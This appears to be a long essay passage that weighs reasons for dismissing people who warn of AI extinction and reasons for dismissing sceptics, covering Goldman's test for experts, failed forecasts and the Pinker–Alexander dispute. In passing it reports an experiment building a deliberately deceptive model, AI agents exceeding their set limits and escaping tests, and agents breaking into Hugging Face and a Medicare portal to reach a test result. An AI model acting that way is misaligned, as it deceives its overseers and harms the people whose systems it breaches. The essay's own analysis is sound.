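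Some AI warnings resemble prophecies about the end of the world, which are unreliable because believers often keep them whatever happens. A useful test is therefore whether people who issue warnings would accept any result as evidence against them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting at Anthropic in which Hubinger presented a plan to build a deliberately deceptive model and see whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told him not to assume his hypothesis was true and said it would be just as interesting if training always worked, an openness that prophets lack. Hubinger then pointed out that if the deception disappeared, they might not have tried hard enough to create it. He had a good scientific reason for saying so, but a person who always says so can never be proved wrong. He could avoid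 this by stating in advance how many failed attempts would change his mind.

### Failed predictions

Ioan Marc Jones compares AI executives to the boy who cried wolf. He argues that people in the industry have made alarming predictions for years and none has come true, so the latest probably won't either. His examples include Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years and Mark Zuckerberg's forecast that everyone would soon live and work in the metaverse. Ball adds that some of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades.

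Most of these predictions were hopes rather than warnings, and Gates's prediction about spam has no bearing on extinction. They do suggest that people in technology expect change too soon, but that is more a reason to doubt Coxon's date of 2030 than to doubt the danger itself.

Failed warnings would be a reason for doubt, but humanity's survival so far is strong evidence against a warning only if the warning gave extinction a high probability by now. Suppose that in 2023 a researcher put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, with the same risk each year. She would have given humanity about a 97% chance of surviving until 2026, and somebody who saw no risk would have given it 100%. These predictions are so close that survival hardly counts against her. If she had put the chance of extinction at 90%, she would have given humanity about a 50% chance of surviving until 2026, and its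 survival would halve the odds that she was right rather than the person who saw no risk. Many people who give warnings also expect the danger to arrive only with systems far more capable than today's, so survival so far is even weaker evidence against them.

Their smaller predictions are easier to check. In October 2026, Jones listed loss of control among the fears that have not "come to pass". But leading laboratories had disclosed a string of cases since July in which AI agents exceeded the limits set for them, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Mitchell would reply that the people in charge were careless and had not lost control, but the claim that nothing of the kind had happened is still too strong.

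Both sides can find embarrassing predictions to quote, and the famous ones are unlikely to be typical. A fair comparison would apply the same scoring rule to every dated forecast that prominent people on each side had published, including the obscure ones.

### Suspect movements and conspiracies

Critics on the left and the right both say that people who warn about AI risk belong to a disreputable movement, but they describe the movement very differently. *Whose Safety?* draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024), who connect prominent thinkers in AI safety to a second wave of eugenics. Gebru and Torres group seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good possible) and longtermism (which gives great weight to people in the far future). Wilcox calls effective altruism a "bizarre, left-wing ideology"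 and notes that Anthropic has hired former Biden officials.

Sacks thinks the movement is organised. He speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and has suggested that somebody "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. *Follow the Power*, by Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that defends Sacks, makes the most detailed case. It cites the Wall Street Journal exclusive, the three advocates who quickly reposted Coxon, and financial ties. In 2025 a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn recommended grants of $516,000 to one of the advocates' groups and more than $2 million to another. Tallinn also led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021.

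The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The events it describes fit a conspiracy, but they also fit a small field in which the same few donors pay for most of the work and colleagues share each other's news. Coxon says he took advice from friends, which would explain the exclusive and the quick reposts without Tallinn's involvement. Tallinn's motive would also be puzzling, because a pause would probably hurt the company he invested in. The accusation is more plausible if his groups want rules that favour Anthropic, but then it depends on Sacks's claim about regulatory capture.

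Emails or contracts from before 8 September would settle whether anybody directed the campaign. It would also help to know whether groups that depend on one donor ever publicly oppose that donor's interests. Wilcox notes that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a centre for AI journalism that has placed fellows at newspapers and magazines, including Fast Company. Yet Fast Company published the article telling AI executives that their talk of doom was bad for their brands. One article proves little, but somebody could compare coverage in outlets that did and didn't take fellows.

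A movement's history is poor evidence about whether its claims are true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and statisticians are right to use it. History does matter to other questions, such as whom safety work protects, the main subject of *Whose Safety?*, because people's commitments can influence which harms they count. Shared funding matters too, because a warning repeated by three groups with one donor comes from fewer than three independent sources.

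### Why the companies keep building

Wilcox accuses Amodei of hypocrisy for warning of doom while his company sells ever more capable models. The underlying argument is that nobody would build something they thought might kill everyone, so the companies building AI don't believe it might.

Anthropic's conduct gives people reason to question its warnings. Reuters points out that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The company told investors that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

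An AI company can believe its own warnings and still build the technology, though some people treat the building as evidence that it doesn't. Anthropic's reason for building, as Vox described it in 2023, is that safety research requires advanced models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, can't find out whether a capable model will deceive its makers without having one. The company also thinks that others would build the technology anyway. Suppose an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if her careful company stays in the race and 22% if it leaves and less careful rivals carry on. She can fully believe in the danger and still think that staying is safer.

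However, this answer depends on how her rivals would respond. If they felt less pressure and slowed down after she left, the risk might fall to 18%, and she should leave. No one can measure a difference of two points, and a person with shares in the company has a strong incentive to choose figures that allow her to stay. If every company reasons this way, they all race and each blames the others. David Hsu, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, made a related criticism to CBS News, saying the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

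The charge of hypocrisy is stronger as criticism of the AI companies than as evidence about AI, and it can't apply to people who have stopped building AI or never started. Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton resigned, and Yudkowsky runs no AI company. Anyone who believes that actions reveal beliefs should therefore take Coxon's warning more seriously than Amodei's. The companies' sincerity would be easier to judge if rivals and governments agreed to a verifiable limit on the pace of development. If Anthropic then looked for ways around the limit, its reasons for racing would look false.

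### What labels convey and whether they work

Critics can express most of these reasons in a single word. "Doomer" suggests that a person's belief comes from a gloomy temperament. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a "control-oriented" doomer who wants to slow AI down and shut out competitors, so there the word also implies an accusation of regulatory capture. "Criti-hype", the word Jones uses, means criticism that advertises the power of the technology it criticizes. "Hoax" is a stronger charge than either, since it implies that somebody is lying and that anyone who believes them has been fooled. Basu notes that Trump has also called his impeachments and the affordability crisis hoaxes.

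The closest experiments suggest that a label by itself does little to reduce belief. Wood reported two in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016). In the first, 150 Americans gave similar likelihood ratings to various historical and speculative theories whether these were labelled "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". In the second, 802 people read a news article about invented political corruption. According to Pacific Standard's *Has ‘Conspiracy Theory’ Lost Its Negative Connotations?*, those who read the words "conspiracy theory" took the allegations as seriously as those who read "corruption allegation".

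Dismissive labels may be a result of disbelief rather than its cause. *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing* (British Psychological Society, 2022) describes research by Karen Douglas and colleagues, who found that people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it. By the same reasoning, someone who calls Soares a doomer has probably already made up their mind. However, a later survey experiment by other researchers concluded that the phrase “conspiracy theory” does influence belief to some extent.

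None of these experiments used "doomer" or "hoax", and none attributed the label to a president. When Trump says "hoax", his supporters also hear their party's leader take a position, which is likely to matter more than the word. Politico was conducting its poll when he used the word, and 44% of his 2024 voters favoured pausing AI development, according to The Blaze. Many of them evidently thought there was something to worry about, though some may have answered before they heard him. A clean test would show people the same warning and randomly describe the speaker as "an AI researcher" or "an AI doomer".

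Labels such as "doomer" might also affect who speaks, without changing what listeners believe. A researcher who expects colleagues to call her a doomer may keep her risk estimate to herself, and an editor may decide not to invite her to write. An experiment on readers would not measure either effect.

### When an outsider may dismiss a claim unexamined

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, credentials and other experts' ratings, interests and biases, and past record. Someone who wants to dismiss a claim unexamined has by definition skipped the arguments. Three of the remaining kinds, together with the cost of being wrong, give a workable test:

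1. **Track record.** Have the speakers often been wrong about similar things?
2. **Interests.** Would they gain from being believed even if the claim were false, and do the people who disagree with them lack such a motive?
3. **Independent support.** Does anyone without that motive, and who didn't simply adopt the speakers' opinion, agree with them?
4. **Cost of being wrong.** If the claim is true, how much would ignoring it cost?

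Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Novices can judge some past answers without expert knowledge because some questions become easy with time. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore check old predictions and trust the people who got them right.

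Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs to show why a source's interests matter. The study found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also have been better at picking promising drugs, but the gap is large enough that readers should want to know who funded a report.

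Goldman's list omits the harm a mistake could do, which is the subject of *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The title sums up the idea that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. Suppose an official thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a warning of extinction is true, and one chance in 1,000 that an inquiry would prevent the disaster if the warning is true. With eight billion lives at risk, the inquiry would save 8,000 lives on average. If she thinks the warning has only one chance in a billion of being true, the average falls to less than a hundredth of a life, and she can reasonably ignore it.

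The answers to the first three questions determine which of these probabilities is sensible. Without them, anyone could demand a hearing by inventing a bigger disaster. If a man who sells survival kits online has already announced three dates for the AI apocalypse and persuaded only his customers, nobody needs to read his fourth announcement, however many deaths he predicts.

The test separates two kinds of claim that are dismissed as marketing. When a company says its new product is too dangerous for general sale, it has an obvious interest in the claim, and often nobody outside has tried the product. A reader loses little by ignoring the announcement until somebody independent has tested it. With the extinction warning, interests don't favour one side, because Amodei has an interest in making it and Jensen Huang has at least as strong an interest in denying it. Hinton has no stake in Anthropic,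 and about half the researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. A sceptic who discounts everything Amodei says still has to explain why Hinton and these researchers agree with him.

Failed predictions are no better a reason for dismissing warnings at present, because the people who warn about AI have a mixed record. Extinction hasn't happened, which is little evidence either way, but agents have escaped from tests, as some of them feared. This could change after 2030, the date Coxon gave, when anyone will be able to see whether he was right. If he and others then move the date to 2035, and later to 2040, listeners will have good reason to ignore their dates, though perhaps not to ignore researchers who never named one.

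Whether dismissing a warning is reasonable also depends on who receives it. A voter who ignores a true warning changes almost nothing, but a government that does so may lose the only chance to act. A busy person may therefore reasonably skip Coxon's thread even if the Senate should not.

Applying the test well takes some of the expertise that the novice lacks. A novice can easily find out who employs Hinton, but will find it harder to tell whether he reached his view independently of the people at Anthropic. Goldman warns that outsiders have difficulty detecting a bias shared by a whole field, because every expert they consult may have it. AI researchers might share an exaggerated idea of their subject's importance, as Ball suspects, or a reluctance to believe that their life's work is dangerous. A novice who can't tell which is more likely has a reason to be unsure about the warnings, but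 not to dismiss them.

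## Reasons given for dismissing sceptics

Warning of extinction by AI was the contrarian position for years, but among American voters the positions have nearly reversed. In Politico's September poll, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so calling the risk negligible is now the contrarian claim. About a quarter of AI researchers still put the risk at 1% or less. Critics say that people who call the risk negligible have been wrong before, profit from public calm, can't face the truth or don't understand the technology, and resemble people who deny climate change.

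### The sceptical case

The strongest sceptical arguments allow that AI may become very capable and question the steps from there to extinction.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people owe their power over the world mostly to their tools, and that AI is another tool. A system's danger depends largely on the access and authority people give it. They would control AI much as engineers control other hazardous systems, with monitoring, audits and permissions no wider than the task requires. They don't think safety has to wait until somebody can give a model the right values. The argument is weakest where companies compete by giving their systems more authority.

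Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, objects that warnings about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. On this view, an AI trying to design a plague would still need a laboratory and many failed attempts. Robbins (2026) adds in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker counts AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as a safeguard.

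Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who dismisses the danger, agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He expects human-level machines to arrive gradually, so engineers can make them safe as they build them, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks language models are the wrong route to such machines because they learn from text and lack a model of the physical world. His claim about language models is the easiest of these to check and has held up worst.

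### Past underestimates

In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could soon answer questions about this correctly. In 2023 he gave a more general reason to expect language models to fail, which is that each word they write has some probability *e* of taking the answer off course. An answer of *n* words then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

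In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody could repair, LeCun's formula would have given the full proof about a three in 100 million chance of being right. His arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are never corrected, and models can go back over their work, especially when a checker rejects a faulty step.

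Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his September letter.

Whether such mistakes discredit a sceptic's view of extinction depends on the reasons for that view. The overall risk is the chance that AI far surpasses people multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. In an example with invented figures, two sceptics both learn from the results of 2026 that the chance of AI far surpassing people is 90%.

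| Sceptic | Chance that AI far surpasses people | Chance of extinction if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted AI's abilities | 5%, now 90% | 50% | 2.5%, now 45% |
| Doubted the danger | 50%, now 90% | 2% | 1%, now 1.8% |

The first has to change sides, while the second can remain a sceptic without being stubborn.

Some sceptics of AI extinction assume that AI will stay limited, while others expect it to become very capable and still doubt that it will kill everyone. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, a September 2026 column mocking Jacob Coxon's warning, says that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity", an argument that works only if AI stays about as capable as autocorrect. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, yet in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*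 he puts extinction by AI on a par with the chance that aliens land tomorrow. Marcus presumes that machines will be superintelligent eventually, but thinks nobody has explained how they would kill everyone. In his essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", the policy writer Dean Ball recalls realising that year that real artificial intelligence might be on the horizon.

A failed forecast about AI's abilities can still weaken scepticism about its dangers. LeCun's confidence that engineers will have time to fix problems depends on slow progress, so faster progress than he expected should worry him. Pinker admitted that he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. This matters more than his admission about language models, because his scepticism about danger in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* relied on engineers routinely making things safe.

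Pinker calls it preposterous to imagine an AI that turns people into raw material for paperclips, a thought experiment in which a machine pursues one trivial goal at any cost. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal considers the Hugging Face attack a real instance of that behaviour at much lower stakes, because the agents broke the law in single-minded pursuit of a test result. The attack shows that systems can pursue a goal in this way, but it is little evidence of whether they could defeat people who were trying to stop them.

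Other sceptical predictions have held up or are not yet due. *AI #196*, which reports the Riemann proof, also says that AIs are still remarkably bad at writing, which fits Pinker's claim that a system can be superb at one thing and poor at another. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI would take decades to transform the economy, and 20 months is too short to test that. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks weaker than the persuasion one because AI's political forecasts have improved with each generation, but that improvement does not show that AI can beat a good team of humans.

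### Interest, fear and standing

Critics of Jensen Huang's reassurances point out that he sells AI chips, and Singal calls it "extremely silly" to treat his calm as a sign that he is unbiased. LeCun now runs a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models have reached a dead end. But that gives him a commercial motive to belittle language models, not to deny the risk of extinction. If anything, someone selling a safer design would profit from fear of the existing one.

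Academics are more likely to have a reputation at stake than a fortune. Pinker put his scepticism in a bestselling book, and changing his mind now would be embarrassing. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered a different motive in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, asking whether he was too much of an academic conformist to endorse an idea that sounded weird. He answered that he had published opinions far more likely to get him into trouble, and that fear of AI was by then respectable enough for Henry Kissinger to discuss in the Wall Street Journal. Most voters now share that fear, so a conformist would have even less reason to be a sceptic, except perhaps inside a university department.

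Stephen Casper holds a combination of views that is hard to explain by self-interest, because no company would pay for it. He is an AI researcher with an MIT doctorate who is about to join Harvard's school of government. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he says he is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence killing everyone, but he supports a pause, taxes and regulation because he fears that a few companies will hold too much power. He also wants less research on aligning superintelligence with its makers' goals, which dismayed Shapira, who campaigns for a pause.

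Another explanation is that sceptics deny the danger to cope with the horrible thought of extinction. In *Why Can't We Just Tell it to Behave?*, Berlinski describes an argument with her friend Dan, who trusts engineers to build guardrails that work. She suspects that he refuses to grasp her point because he finds the idea of an AI with Mozart's gifts so threatening. But Dan is hardly avoiding unpleasant thoughts, since he expects AI to take away the livelihoods and sense of purpose of billions of people. Pinker, too, takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. If fear produced their scepticism, it would be odd for them to accept these other dangers.

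*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a 2018 Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, defends people who warn about AI, but its argument is also a good reply to critics who say that sceptics are in denial. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had suggested that technology executives imagine a ruthless AI because they are picturing their own companies. Alexander answered that anyone can find such resemblances, and they will always sound plausible. He joked that perhaps physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists suck up all the university's money.

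Some critics dismiss sceptics for lacking the technical knowledge to judge AI risk. In 2022 Pinker and Aaronson debated publicly, and at length, whether larger language models would keep improving. Two readers commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* regret that Pinker shows no familiarity with instrumental convergence or with corrigibility, meaning an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. They are pointing to a real mistake. Pinker objects to the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", but instrumental convergence would lead an AI to seek power without any such lust. Critics can explain this mistake without mentioning Pinker's profession. The complaint also doesn't apply to sceptics in general, since LeCun and Casper have the technical knowledge.

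*AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) argues in its subtitle that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal points to a mundane danger, which the laboratories are making worse by fixating on a "machine god". Computer security specialists can judge whether ordinary precautions would have stopped that breach, but their training doesn't tell them what a far more capable system could do. Marcus Hutchins, who found the switch that slowed the WannaCry attack in 2017, has gone further and said he doesn't believe superintelligence is physically possible, but his career gives him no special authority on that question.

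### The comparison with climate denial

Shapira (2026), in *My Back & Forth with Marcus Hutchins on X*, says he documents how "AI doom denialists" argue. The word "denialists" recalls climate denial, and the comparison has some basis. In both cases an industry stands to lose from regulation, some sceptics demand near-certainty before anyone acts, and Donald Trump has called the danger a hoax.

People call climate sceptics deniers because they reject a finding that nearly all climate scientists accept on the basis of measurements. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about extinction, and there are no comparable measurements of the risk. Comparing a sceptic of AI risk to a climate denier would be fair if the sceptic denied that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the comparison may suit some of Hutchins's conduct better than Kaplan's or Casper's. Shapira says Hutchins attributed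 to him a quote he had never said, declined to discuss it and blocked him. Hutchins had dismissed the warning without considering the reasons for it. People who call all sceptics denialists also dismiss them without considering their reasons.

### Alexander and Pinker

Alexander and Pinker argued in public from September to November 2026, and both of them mixed arguments about AI with complaints about each other.

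The dispute began on 20 September, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people "paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in a debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, or that they can't be trusted because they live unconventional lives. These accusations concerned Pinker's conduct and did not address the risk of extinction.

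Pinker (2026) declined the debate in his reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought formal debates reward quick put-downs and depend on who is in the audience, and he suggested that bets be on verifiable predictions rather than audience votes. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, called Alexander's integrity inspiring, and said he had called scenarios preposterous but never people. He then made four arguments about AI.

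Pinker is right to distinguish ideas from people, but he has not always done so. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people worried about extinction start with a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another". This is an important objection to their argument, since a chain of ten steps that are each 80% likely holds only about 11% of the time. In the same passage he remarks that these people share bad habits, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements, though membership has no bearing on whether their assumptions are dubious.

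Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that if later models keep improving they will at some point pass people. Against the view that intelligence isn't a single quantity, he cited research in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, and similar findings in rats and primates. He also cited a joke paper from 2017 which "proves" that machines can never be larger than people, because a thing may be long but thin, or wide but hollow, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

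This is a strong answer to the claim that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's point that knowledge has to come from observation and experiment, because abilities that rise together might still all be limited by that requirement.

Alexander then turned to Pinker's record, quoting predictions from 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger versions would keep failing at such tasks. The record is relevant here because, if Pinker's account of intelligence led him to expect failures that didn't happen, that counts against the account. But Alexander overstates the record a little. His 2023 example is Pinker's remark that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially", which someone could doubt while still expecting steady improvement.

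The rest of Alexander's criticism was about Pinker's character. He wrote that he would have liked to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence, and to watch him squirm. Some years earlier he had advised the opposite, in a passage collected in Stafforini's *Steven Pinker*. There he laughs at people who say they have lost respect for Pinker over AI, and tells them to treat Pinker as a black box that produces arguments and to keep the good ones. That is sound advice for readers with time to sort the arguments. Alexander might say that most people don't have time and rely on Pinker's reputation instead, which would make Pinker's conduct a public matter, but not evidence about AI.

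Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on 23 November, and its first heading is "Really? Really?" He opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, where an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones hunt down the survivors. The passage sounds absurd, partly because any story that detailed is unlikely to come true exactly as told. But the total risk is the sum over all the ways a disaster could happen, so one implausible story doesn't show that the total is low. Pinker also remarks that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away. A hurried reader might take 2027 as the date of extinction, which the scenario places three years later.

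Pinker's criticism of Alexander's numbers is stronger. He cites estimates of extinction risk ranging from one in five to one in three, and Robbins reports that he called such figures "moods with decimal points". This is a fair objection to the method, and the AI Impacts finding that people's estimates depend partly on the form in which they are asked to answer lends it some support. But a vague estimate can still be the best available, and Pinker's view that the danger is exaggerated also implies a rough estimate.

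Robbins, who scores the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, gives Pinker two and a half points and Alexander one. She also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. In practice they disagree mostly about speed. Alexander wants an international agreement to slow development, while Pinker trusts careful engineering, independent oversight and legal accountability.

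### How the two cases compare

Critics use nearly the same grounds against both kinds of contrarian.

| Ground | Against people who warn | Against sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts | the disaster hasn't come | AI did what they said it couldn't |
| Interest | AI companies gain from seeming powerful | chip makers gain from calm |
| Psychology | they have absorbed science fiction or a religion | they can't bear the truth |
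| Standing | engineers don't understand war | psychologists don't understand AI |
| Association | effective altruism, eugenics | climate denial |

Dismissals based on psychology or association are weak in both columns, for the same reasons. Past forecasts are more useful, but they test claims about ability better than claims about extinction. The claim that AI will never do mathematics, a premise of the sceptical case, can be refuted within a few years, while the claim that AI won't kill everyone will look right every year until it happens, if it ever does. The public record therefore probably makes sceptics look worse than they deserve on ability and better than they deserve on extinction.

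People who warn about AI risk are also accused of encouraging violence, which sceptics rarely are. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The attacker had written about 30 messages in an online chat run by the campaign group Pause AI, and critics blamed the people who warn of extinction. In Shapira's *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, the short seller Steven Balik calls Eliezer Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Shapira, himself a member of Pause AI, replies that other members had told the man that violence was not what they do. The attack gives campaigners a reason to choose their words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, just as a company's carelessness has no bearing on whether a sceptic such as Pinker is right.

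The largest difference is in how much harm a mistake does. A government that wrongly ignores a sceptic may delay a useful technology, which is a much smaller loss than extinction. Some people dismiss sceptics for this reason, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a ten-year pause would delay medical advances that save a million lives a year, so that ten million people would die as a result. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than were lost to the delay only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. (Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller.) If an official puts the risk at 10%, the pause would need to remove only about an eightieth of it. If she agrees with a sceptic that the risk is one in 10,000, even a pause that removed all of it would lose more lives than it saved. She can't work out which estimate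 to use from the size of the disaster alone, so she has to hear the sceptic's reasons as well.
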